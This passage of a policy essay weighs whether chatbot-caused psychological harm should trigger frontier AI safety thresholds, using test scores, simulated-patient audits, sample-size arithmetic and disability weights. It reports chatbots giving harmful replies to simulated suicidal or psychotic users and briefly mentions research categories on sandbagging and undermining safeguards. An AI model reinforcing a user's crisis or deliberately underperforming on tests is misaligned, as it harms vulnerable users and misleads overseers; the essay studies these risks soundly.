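| Share above the cut-off before | Share after a shift of 0.085 SD | Extra people per 100 million | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.8% | 2.8 million | 11% |
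| 10% | 11.6% | 1.6 million | 16% |
| 1% | 1.25% | 250,000 | 25% |

When a population's average mental health worsens slightly, a stricter cut-off for illness gives fewer extra cases but a larger percentage increase. The most severe conditions could therefore increase by the largest percentage.

This calculation assumes that an effect on American college students in 2004–2006 would also occur in a general population, that scores follow a normal distribution, that everyone's score shifts by the same amount, and that crossing the cut-off means becoming ill. The last assumption is especially doubtful because, as Sun and colleagues stress, the usual cut-offs are for screening and don't separate the well from the sick. Braghieri and colleagues' own conversion gives a rise of 2 percentage points from a baseline of 25%, compared with 2.8 from the simple calculation.

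The normal distribution is also least reliable at the extremes. Psychosis, for instance, may not be just the far end of a scale that includes everyone, so the bottom row of the table is the least certain.

*The Idea of Uniform Change*, by Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian, questions whether whole populations shift together, as Rose supposed. If they don't, the estimate that 1.6 million people per 100 million would cross the 10% cut-off could be too low or too high. If a tenth of people got worse by 0.85 SD and nobody else changed, the average would still move by 0.085 SD, but about 2.3 million would cross. If the change affected only people with very few symptoms, almost nobody would.

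Rose's arithmetic also helps reconcile the two accounts of COVID-19. Santomauro and colleagues estimated that about 2.5% of the world's population would have had depression in 2020 without the pandemic. A shift of 0.12 SD, which Sun and colleagues call minimal, would raise this to about 3.25%, an increase of almost a third. The two teams' results for depression are therefore compatible, but their results for anxiety aren't, because a shift of 0.05 SD would increase prevalence by only about 11%, less than half of the estimated 25.6%.

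A small average change in chatbot users' mental health can therefore mean that many more people are ill. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots found differences in emotional health of no more than about 0.05 SD. If chatbots worsened the scores of 900 million users by that much, and 10% were already above the cut-off, about 8 million more people would cross it. The trial doesn't show that this is happening, but it was too small to rule it out.

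Such a shift would be very hard to detect once almost everyone used chatbots. Rose warned that when a whole population is exposed to a cause, comparing the sick with the healthy shows only who is most susceptible to it. Braghieri and colleagues could measure Facebook's effect because some colleges got access later than others. If a chatbot reaches everyone at once, researchers can only compare heavy users with light users, who may have differed to begin with.

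## Can psychological harm be measured well enough to set a threshold?

Developers can measure a chatbot's replies to distressed users well enough to set a threshold for its behavior. Nobody can yet measure how many people a chatbot makes ill, so a threshold that required proof of thousands of extra cases would probably never be triggered.

To get from a test score to a number of extra illnesses, a researcher has to make four inferences:

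1. From the test to real conversations. Testers pick hard cases, so a score doesn't show how often real users get a bad reply.
2. From the reply to its effect on the user. The same words might calm one person and feed another person's delusion.
3. From the effect to a lasting disorder. Most people recover from a bad evening, and finding those who don't means following them for months and diagnosing them.
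4. From disorders to extra disorders. Some users would have become ill anyway, and the chatbot is responsible only for the difference.

If the estimate at each of the four steps were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the final figure would be wrong by a factor of 81.

### OpenAI's tests

On its October 2025 mental health test, OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 27% of the time and the October version 93%.

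The scores have not been stable. The August model scored 51% for emotional reliance in October, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later, reported 69% for the same model. Presumably the test or the grader had changed, and OpenAI had warned that the tests might evolve. If the pass mark had been 60%, the model would have failed in October and passed in November.

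OpenAI also tried GPT-5.1 Instant on some real users before the full launch. The model scored 88% on the scripted mental health test, against 94% for the October model, but seemed to do slightly better than the October model with real users. Both results could be right, because the scripted conversations are close to a worst case, while live measurements cover ordinary use. The scripted conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models. Bad replies are so rare in ordinary use that the live results had "wide error bars".

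OpenAI has since added tests in which an AI plays the user and responds to whatever the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that these tests count every reply in the conversation, while the older ones judge only the last. These are the shares of acceptable replies in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026):

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
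|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 81.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Self-harm | 84.2% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

Between OpenAI's last two models, the rate of bad replies about emotional reliance in testing rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI said the change was not statistically significant and it had seen no such increase among real users. It released the model and promised to investigate why the test results differed from the user data. But a test that can't distinguish a roughly sevenfold increase from chance is too small to support a strict threshold. The mental health test has become too easy, so two models that both score about 100% on it could still differ in safety.

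Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that these tests measure only whether the model broke a policy, when what matters is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A chatbot could follow every rule and still leave a suicidal person feeling brushed off.

In its document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier documents are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and test conversations keep changing. Updating a test makes sense when models have outgrown it, but a threshold needs some continuity, so OpenAI would have to keep running an old version alongside each new one.

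### Simulated patients

Academic researchers have built more demanding tests. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases of people who came to serious harm after using chatbots. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, sex, income and circumstances. In each scenario the person deteriorates in stages toward an outcome such as a suicidal crisis or severe anorexia. Four models answered the person's messages, and a smaller GPT-5 model judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

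The grader rated 53% of the replies helpful and 37% harmful. GPT-5 had the highest share of helpful replies (87%), and a model popular for role-play and companionship had the lowest (26%). Even GPT-5 was helpful less often at the first signs of trouble (76%) than in a late-stage crisis (93%), though an early reply may have the best chance of preventing a crisis.

One simulated user in a suicidal crisis mentioned putting the utility bills on automatic payment and preparing a folder of documents for a niece. Google's Gemma model praised this as practical. A grader who saw only the reply couldn't tell that it was harmful, because the same reply would be fine for most people who mention making these arrangements.

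The design has serious limits. The researchers generated all of the user's messages in advance, so the user gets worse however good the replies are, and the test can't show whether a good reply helps. The grader had the story's planned ending but not the earlier messages between the user and the model. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages and a related model graded the replies, which may have favored GPT-5.

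*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who reacted to the chatbots' replies. An AI played users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with something risky. It played each of the 30 combinations three times with each chatbot, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another AI scored the chatbots' behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

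Simulated users with psychosis or mania got the most worrying replies, and replies tended to get worse as a conversation went on. Users without a vulnerability got less worrying replies, even when they had the same aims. Newer models mostly did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst.

Anthropic's models played both the user and the judge, which could have favored Claude. When the researchers gave both roles to an OpenAI model, Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still better than GPT-5's original score. But if the threshold had been 1.5, whether Claude met it would have depended on whose model played the two roles.

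The simulated users in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study were trying to make the chatbots fail, and most real users aren't. The results therefore can't be a minimum for how often ordinary users get bad replies, although the researchers call them a "risk floor".

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) goes further by simulating what happens to the patient after the conversation. Nine evaluators found the simulated harms more convincing than the simulated patients, rating the harms 4.27 on average for clinical sense and the patients 3.63 for authenticity. But a simulated breakdown is a model's prediction of how a person would react, however realistic it looks. Google's manipulation experiments at least measured real people before and after a conversation.

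### Who grades the replies, and do they agree?

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies, and they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71–77% of the time. Two people who each accepted half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians did much better than guessing but were far from a consensus.

Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. When two clinicians rated the same reply, their ratings correlated at 0.41, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. An individual clinician's ratings correlated slightly better with the AI judge's, at 0.49. Two AI judges from different companies scored whole conversations, and their scores correlated much more closely, at 0.91.

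This doesn't mean that the AI judges are more accurate. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates reliability, whether a measure gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. Two language models trained on similar text could consistently make the same mistake.

Disagreement among clinicians doesn't rule out a threshold. On the stricter measure of reliability, a single clinician's rating scored 0.31. By a standard formula, the average of ten clinicians' ratings would score about 0.82, although paying ten clinicians to read every reply would be expensive. The AI judge also almost perfectly separated conversations the researchers had prepared as clearly high-risk from those prepared as clearly low-risk. A rule against flagrant failures therefore looks feasible, but a rule that depended on the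 difference between a 4 and a 5 would lead to constant disputes.

The choice of measure also matters. Clinicians found that the October update to GPT-5 gave 39% fewer bad replies than the older GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Compared with the August version of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that the update reduced bad replies by 65% among real users, and its automated test results imply a reduction of about 90%. These figures don't contradict one another, but a threshold would have to specify which measure to use.

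### From test scores to real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared how Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, performed in tests and in real use. On published tests about suicide and self-harm, Ash's failure rate ranged from 0.4% to 11.3%. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three mentions of self-harm that received no crisis resources, a rate of 0.015%, and no such cases for suicide risk.

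The two rates were measured differently. The tests used the model alone, while real users also had a separate safety system that could show them a crisis banner. The 11.3% includes every direct answer to a question about suicide, even advice to someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts. Clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged and the safety system had missed, so failures that both missed weren't counted. Four of the six authors work for Ash's developer. Tests full of hard cases probably exaggerate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, but the true failure rate could be well above 0.015%.

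OpenAI has a promising way to narrow this gap. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply and labeled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break OpenAI's harassment policy, before any other safeguards. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Rewriting one reply also can't show how a months-long conversation would have gone if the new model had taken part from the start.

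### An illustration: a 5% rise in suicides

Even a perfect test of replies wouldn't show how many people a chatbot harms. The following example is illustrative, and the 5% effect is invented.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users. Without it, 9 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, which is close to the global average and comes to 81,000 deaths. If the chatbot raised that rate by 5%, about 4,000 more people would die each year, which fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

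The most convincing way to detect the rise would be to assign people randomly to use the chatbot or not, and count the deaths in each group. The number of deaths varies by chance, so the groups have to be large enough for a real difference to stand out. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a rare outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

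n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk without the chatbot (0.00009) and p₂ the risk with it (0.0000945). The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study would need about 71 million people per group, followed for a year. About 6,400 deaths would be expected in the group without the chatbot and 6,700 in the group with it.

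A protective effect would be just as hard to detect. If the chatbot prevented 4,000 suicides a year, a trial would need about 68 million people per group to show it. So if a trial with a few thousand participants finds no effect on suicide, that is almost no evidence either way.

More common outcomes are much easier to study:

| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Suicides rise by 5% | 71 million |
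| Suicides double | 260,000 |
| Depression rises from 10% to 10.5% of people | 58,000 |
| Average symptoms worsen by 0.05 SD | 6,300 |

A trial with 6,300 people per group is expensive but possible, and the Facebook deactivation experiment was larger. Researchers could therefore detect a small shift in average symptoms long before they could detect any suicides that might follow.

Researchers could also compare existing chatbot users with non-users, which could provide tens of millions of records. The main problem would then be bias. If users were already 5% more likely to die by suicide, perhaps because lonely people use chatbots more, the comparison would show a 5% higher suicide rate among users even if chatbots had no effect.

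### Weighing illness against death

Counting only deaths would miss most psychological harm. Health researchers put illness and death on the same scale with disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The Global Burden of Disease study derived its weights mainly from surveys in which people read descriptions of two people's health problems and chose which person was healthier. It gives mild depression a weight of 0.145, moderate depression 0.396 and severe depression 0.658.

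Multiplying the weight by the number of people and the duration in years gives the years of healthy life lost. A death counts as the loss of all the years the person would otherwise have lived. The table assumes 40 years lost per death, and all the events are invented.

| Event | Calculation | Healthy years lost | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack kills 5,000 people | 5,000 × 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
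| A million people have moderate depression for six months | 1,000,000 × 0.396 × 0.5 | 198,000 | 4,950 |
| A million people have mild depression for six months | 1,000,000 × 0.145 × 0.5 | 72,500 | about 1,800 |
| Ten thousand people have acute psychosis for a month | 10,000 × 0.778 ÷ 12 | about 650 | 16 |
| 350 million people have mild anxiety for a week | 350,000,000 × 0.030 ÷ 52 | about 200,000 | about 5,000 |

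By this measure, a million six-month cases of moderate depression are about as bad as an attack that kills 5,000 people. Some readers will find that reasonable, because each case is a serious loss and there are so many of them.

The last row is harder to accept, because hardly anyone thinks an anxious week for 350 million people is as bad as 5,000 deaths. But if small harms add up, enough of them will outweigh any disaster. A framework could avoid this result by counting only disorders above a minimum severity and duration, though any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

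The figure for psychosis seems too low. The weights measure only health, so a month of psychosis counts as a month of illness, however long its other consequences last. Lost autonomy doesn't count at all, because someone whom a chatbot tricks into changing their vote is as healthy as before.

The figures for the attack also leave out the survivors' trauma, the families' grief, and the panic and overwhelmed hospitals that might follow. They don't reflect that death is permanent, while most people recover from depression. Some people object to the scale itself, because it treats the death of a 70-year-old as a smaller loss than the death of a 20-year-old and seems to imply that a year of a disabled person's life is worth less. Its defenders reply that the weights describe loss of health, not the value of a life, but a company that used them to decide which harms to prevent would be treating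 them as measures of value.

A more basic problem is that the calculation requires the number of cases the chatbot caused, which nobody knows. Estimates using disability weights can show that mass illness could be as great a loss as the disasters frameworks already cover, but they are too sensitive to assumptions to determine when a developer must hold back a model.

### Ethical limits and company data

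Weilnhammer and colleagues used simulations partly because it would be unethical to let a chatbot reinforce a real patient's delusions. If a participant in an ordinary trial becomes suicidal, the researchers have to step in, so they never learn what would have happened if they hadn't. Keeping people away from chatbots for a year might also harm any who rely on one for support.

Researchers can more easily justify testing a protection. They could give half the users a model that pushes back harder on delusions and see whether those users do better than the rest. They could also study a feature that a company releases in some places before others, much as economists studied Facebook's arrival at colleges.

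Companies already run similar comparisons. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant to some users and an older model to others, then compared how often the two models gave bad replies. Its published results describe the replies but not what happened to the users.

A company with 900 million users is one of the few organizations that could assemble two groups of 71 million. It has records of which model each person used, for how long and what they talked about, but usually not of who was later hospitalized or died. Someone would have to link its records to those of health services for the same people, ideally with their consent. Chat records are some of the most intimate a company holds, so privacy is a real obstacle. But AI companies could share them with researchers under strict conditions, as hospitals already do with psychiatric records.

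For now, outside researchers mostly have to test chatbots without access to the full consumer product. Weilnhammer and colleagues used the interface that companies provide for software developers, which leaves out many of its features, such as memory of past conversations and extra safety filters. Memory might strengthen a delusion and a filter might interrupt it, so the consumer product could be more or less dangerous than the audit suggests.

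Independent tests can still find important failures. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions. The first independent safety review of the product, by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, appeared after the launch. It found that the chatbot showed suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves (Becker's Behavioral Health, *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, 2026).

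### Are biological and cyber thresholds any better?

Biological and cyber thresholds rest on somewhat better measurements, but they also depend on indirect evidence and expert judgment.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant's biology knowledge partly with 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the 54% that 19 PhD scientists achieved as a group. OpenAI treated the model as High risk for biology anyway.

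Nobody made a virus in these tests, so to infer deaths from the scores, OpenAI has to assume that someone wants to build a biological weapon, that the model's answers would help, that the person could produce and release the weapon, and that many people would die. Those assumptions are at least as uncertain as the ones needed to link a bad reply to a case of depression.

The biology tests have two advantages over the psychological tests. A question about a failed experiment has a right answer, and the experts' scores give OpenAI a standard that doesn't depend on its own policies. Psychological tests could have a similar standard if trained crisis counselors responded to the same simulated users as the models.

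Cyber tests are more direct, because a model either breaks into a test system or it doesn't. Testers can check much of what earned GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating, such as the ability to exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. They must still guess how much damage real attackers would do.

Psychological harm is easier to study than physical catastrophe in one respect, because researchers can study people who already use chatbots. If a test predicted that a new model would make more users dependent, a developer could check within months. The data that would confirm a prediction about a biological weapon would come from a disaster everyone wants to prevent.

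Even the numerical thresholds for physical catastrophe lack a firm basis. Anthropic's 2023 policy set nearly the same thresholds for deaths and economic damage as OpenAI's framework, but counted only harm that a model had directly caused. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for the figures and argued that "directly caused" could exclude disasters to which a model only contributed. That exclusion matters even more for psychological harm, since a chatbot is rarely the only cause of a suicide.

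OpenAI also handles uncertainty differently for cybersecurity and emotional reliance. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant as High for cybersecurity based on the model's performance at a much higher reasoning setting than users would get. That result might overstate the danger, but it led to stronger safeguards. The same model's emotional reliance score fell, and this did not delay its release.

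## Should psychological harm trigger capability thresholds?

There should probably be a capability threshold for highly persuasive AI, but not for mental illness from ordinary chatbot use, even though the latter may be doing more damage today. More capable models aren't consistently worse for their users, so a capability threshold would often hold back the wrong model. Mental health therefore needs a different trigger, but tests for it should still be able to delay a release.

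### The four routes under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It did not explain which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet, so the judgments in this table are not the company's.

| Route | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
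| Manipulation | Yes, through mass fraud or deadly health advice | Partly; experiments measure changed minds, not the damage that follows | Possibly, but a stolen election alone doesn't count | Probably; talking to millions of people one by one used to take an army of persuaders | Often; lost savings and cast votes are hard to get back |
| Coordinated harassment | Yes, through automated blackmail | Partly; testers can check whether a model makes threats and fakes, not how many people will use them | Possibly, and more easily if psychiatric injuries count | Partly; the scale is new, but cheap older models are good enough | Yes; victims suffer at once, and nobody can recall every copy of an image |
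| Traumatic content | Weakly; the link between viewing and lasting illness is uncertain | Poorly; the main studies used real footage | Doubtful | Partly; real footage is already plentiful | Partly; the shock is immediate but usually fades |
| Ordinary chatbot use | Yes, through a small rise in suicides among very many users | Partly; tests measure replies, not illness | Possibly | Probably; nothing in 2021 could hold a convincing conversation with hundreds of millions of people | Unclear; the harm builds slowly, but a death is permanent |

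No route clearly meets all five criteria. Manipulation comes closest, but only if it leads to the casualties or economic damage in OpenAI's definition. Although harassment seems a strong candidate, a threshold for writing threats wouldn't help a developer decide which release to delay. Models have been able to write threats for years, so nearly every new model would cross it.

Measurement is a weakness for all four, but OpenAI hasn't applied that criterion very strictly elsewhere. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", so it seems unfair to reject manipulation because nobody can trace how changing someone's mind leads to a death. OpenAI could reply that runaway self-improvement would be far worse than anything a persuasive chatbot might do, which would justify acting on weaker evidence.

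Psychological harm could also qualify through its economic cost. If chatbots worsened the average symptoms of 900 million users by 0.05 SD, about 8 million more people could cross a cut-off for illness. At $25,000 each in treatment and lost work (an invented and rather high figure), the total would be $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition even if nobody died.

### Is psychosis a "grave injury"?

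OpenAI doesn't define "grave injury", but its reasons for setting a high bar don't depend on the injury being physical, even though most readers probably think of wounds. A chemical attack that left 3,000 survivors with permanent lung damage would clearly count. It would be odd to exclude the same attack if it left them with permanent post-traumatic stress disorder instead.

A legal definition of harm can cover both kinds, though that doesn't settle what OpenAI meant. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) points out that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

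Including psychiatric injury would require a minimum severity, such as a hospital stay or a disorder that lasts six months, just as physical injury needs a minimum that excludes bruises. Under such a rule, a few thousand chatbot-induced psychoses could count as severe harm, though OpenAI would still have to show that the chatbot had caused them. If no minimum is set, the company can decide after the event whether the victims' injuries were serious enough.

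### Does the fifth criterion exclude slow harms?

As worded, OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable would cover a slow psychological harm if nobody could remedy it. An epidemic isn't instantaneous either, since it takes weeks or months to kill people. It qualifies because people may have no feasible way to stop it, and OpenAI notes that a new pathogen could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards".

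In practice, the criterion makes slow harms easy to leave out, because a developer can nearly always say that it could retrain or withdraw the chatbot. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days when it made the chatbot too flattering, but that remedy was available because people quickly noticed the flattery.

Suppose instead that a chatbot causes 4,000 extra suicides a year, or about 77 a week, and nobody notices for a year. Withdrawing it then would prevent future deaths, but 4,000 people would already have died. Withdrawal also isn't really feasible as a remedy unless someone can tell when it's needed, and a randomized trial would need about 140 million participants to detect an effect that small. The company might therefore take much longer than a year to notice.

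Slow harm also attracts less attention. The Hemingway Report's *All the harm we cannot see* tells the story of Marcus, whose use of AI gradually changes him, though he never reaches a crisis. Hospitals wouldn't record a change like that, and journalists probably wouldn't write about it.

The answer also depends on which event OpenAI calls the "outcome", so it could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. One user's suicide is an immediate and permanent harm, but most people affected by a slow rise in depression across a population will eventually recover.

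The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this criterion when Meta first proposed it and again when OpenAI adopted it. But his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts the basic idea that there is good reason to leave out harms people can deal with after they start. The same reasoning could weaken the case for other categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post by another critic, argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes while the developer keeps control of the model, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. If that isn't reassuring enough for biology, we shouldn't automatically accept it for a chatbot whose harm is much harder to spot.

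### The dispute over dropping persuasion

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion in April 2025 divided experts. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Revenue can't fully explain the change, since OpenAI has since slowed the release of Astra because of its cybersecurity threshold.

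Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, made the more precise complaint that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models began to approach them. OpenAI could have answered this by publishing tests that showed its models were well below its old High level for persuasion, but it cited none when it explained the change.

Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context. Persuasion that most adults resist may be very dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or to people in authoritarian states. This is a good criticism of any threshold based on the average person, including OpenAI's old one, whose top level required a model that could convince almost anyone.

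An AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI, however, told Fortune that the company's terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He said the risk was hard to test for before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories, but a fraudster could use much the same persuasive skill.

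*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion, saying it "seems right", even though it calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety". Its author is somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but much less worried about models that change people's political views, which was OpenAI's main concern in 2023. A threshold for deception could therefore win over some people who didn't want the persuasion threshold back.

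OpenAI's position became harder to defend in May 2026, when its Frontier Governance Framework listed harmful manipulation among the categories that pose "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The listing has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements, and its examples of severe harm start at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When it published the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

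Even in the newer document, OpenAI commits to little on manipulation. The document describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so a model would not reach a higher tier by becoming more persuasive.

### The case for counting psychological harm

The moral case for counting psychological harm is that equal suffering deserves equal concern. A person who cannot work or get out of bed for a year loses that year whether the cause is a damaged spine or severe depression. If thousands of spinal injuries this disabling would justify delaying a model, so should thousands of equally disabling cases of depression.

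Defenders of the existing frameworks can reply that leaving a harm out of the thresholds doesn't mean it is unimportant. That is a good answer for harms too small to meet the thresholds, which OpenAI says its other safety work addresses. But it doesn't justify leaving out harms as large as those the thresholds cover, such as five thousand suicides, which are as many deaths as a terrorist attack that kills five thousand people.

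The number of users strengthens the case, because even a very rare harm can affect thousands of people. A developer can also change overnight how its chatbot treats every user, which no therapist or newspaper could do.

But scale also multiplies the benefits. If a chatbot talked two people out of suicide for every one it pushed toward it, restricting the chatbot could lead to more deaths. Nobody knows whether the actual ratio is better or worse. A developer about to change how a chatbot talks to 900 million people has good reason to find out rather than assume the answer is favorable.

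Suicide is clearly a grave injury, but its cause is harder to establish. According to a somewhat dated National Academy of Sciences report cited in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, about half of those who kill themselves are being treated for a mental illness at the time. That doesn't mean treatment killed them, since people at risk look for help. Some now look for it from a chatbot, so conversations with ChatGPT in someone's last weeks don't show that it contributed to the death. The content of those conversations matters more. If the chatbot encouraged the person to die or helped with a plan, the person's existing illness is no more an excuse than it would be for a therapist who did the same.

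Critics also complain that AI companies treat dangerous requests and desperate people very differently. A chatbot refuses outright when someone asks for help with a nerve agent, but when someone says they want to die, it gives them a hotline number and the conversation may continue for hours.

As a complaint about replies, this is mostly wrong. Refusing to explain nerve agents deprives hardly anyone of something they need, while ending a conversation with a suicidal person could cut off the only one they are having. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, points out that some users don't want to be passed on to a human and prefer talking to AI. A hard stop would do nothing to change their minds. (A hotline number on its own may not do much for them either.)

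The complaint is much stronger when applied to releases. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches its High level for biology without adequate safeguards, but a worse score on emotional reliance didn't delay GPT-5.5 Instant. It is hard to see why uncertainty about harm to vulnerable users should count for so much less than uncertainty about biological risk.

### York's argument for a limited expansion

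Fearnley and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, offer a way to include psychological harm without including every other kind of harm. They start from system safety, an engineering discipline that grew up around industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Its practitioners try to reduce the risk of harm, traditionally physical harm, to an acceptable level. This focus worked well because the machines of the time could do little other damage, but a chatbot can drive someone to despair.

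Many researchers want AI safety to cover systemic harms too, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy, but Fearnley and colleagues disagree. They argue that these harms develop over many years and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so safety engineers have no workable method for estimating them. They also worry that "safety" would come to mean anything good, and quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched the term to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

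They think psychological harm is more manageable because it happens to particular people and clinicians have ways to assess it. Their example is a bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For a chatbot that produces abusive content:

1. A cause might be that the developer monitors the chatbot too little.
2. More adversarial testing, placed between the cause and the event, could stop the abuse from happening.
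3. The consequences range from brief upset to serious psychological harm.
4. A limit on how much someone can use the chatbot, placed between the event and the consequences, could make them less severe.

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration. But a system is unsafe only if it poses an unacceptable risk. A small chance of mild frustration is acceptable, so a chatbot isn't unsafe just because it is annoying.

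The proposal is a good answer to people who fear that counting psychological harm means counting every social problem. It is less helpful for setting frontier thresholds, because a threshold has to specify how much suffering is unacceptable, and the diagram doesn't show this.

The boundary with systemic harm is also blurrier than the paper suggests. One of its examples is an AI assistant that handles routine telephone appointments for the British health service. Doctors might then see only the difficult cases and burn out faster. The harm would come from how the hospital had reorganized its work, not from an abusive message. Facebook's effect on American colleges was similar, since a student could feel it partly through what everyone else was doing.

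York's definition would also leave out much of what OpenAI feared in 2023. A voter tricked by a chatbot suffers no distress if they are happy with their choice. So a threshold for election manipulation needs a different argument from the one for treating mental illness as a safety problem.

### The case against

Frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent a small number of disasters, and adding any other harm could make developers worse at preventing them. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as a way to identify abilities that could enable "extreme harms". Google DeepMind (2025) likewise reserves its thresholds for threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance". Such governance takes substantial resources. OpenAI's new monitoring, developed as Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity, adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reported in August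 2026.

Even a small distraction could matter if the potential disaster is large enough. Suppose adding a category for psychological harm distracted a company and raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by 0.001 percentage points. That would add 10,000 deaths on average, more than the 4,000 suicides in the earlier example.

But nobody knows whether another category would have any such effect, and the same calculation could justify dropping almost anything else a company does. Psychiatrists who study emotional reliance wouldn't otherwise be securing Astra. Leaders who review every category are the most likely to be distracted, but they could protect their time by having only the worst mental health results escalated to them. Although dilution is a good reason to keep the list short, it is a fairly weak reason to exclude a harm that has probably already killed people.

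A better objection is that the evidence on causation is weak. Month-long trials find little effect on the average user, and nobody knows how many people chatbots have made ill. A company that held back a useful model on this evidence might not prevent any harm.

OpenAI doesn't demand proof of past harm for its other categories, though. It acknowledges that it may need strong safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". This makes sense for weapons, because the first conclusive evidence could be a pandemic. With chatbots, a company can start cautiously and learn from how people respond, so weak evidence is more tolerable at the start, but only if the company then collects better evidence and acts on it.

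Psychological harm also depends more on a product's design and reach than on the model's abilities, which is rarely true of harm from weapons. A role-play app built on an old model could be much worse for a lonely teenager than the most capable model. In simulated crises, GPT-5 gave a far higher share of helpful replies than a model popular for companionship, and in a separate audit, newer models mostly did better than older ones. A capability threshold could therefore delay a safer model without restricting a more dangerous one.

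This is a strong argument against a capability threshold for mental health, but a weaker reason to leave mental health out of frameworks altogether. OpenAI already applies its framework to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, including major new features. It also defines two of its research categories, Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and Undermining Safeguards, by a model's "ability and propensity". So OpenAI has accepted that a model's tendencies and the way it is deployed can matter as much as its capabilities.

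Restrictions also deprive people of a model's benefits. Therapy chatbots show some promise, and many people have no therapist. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that the damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. He calls this a high bar.

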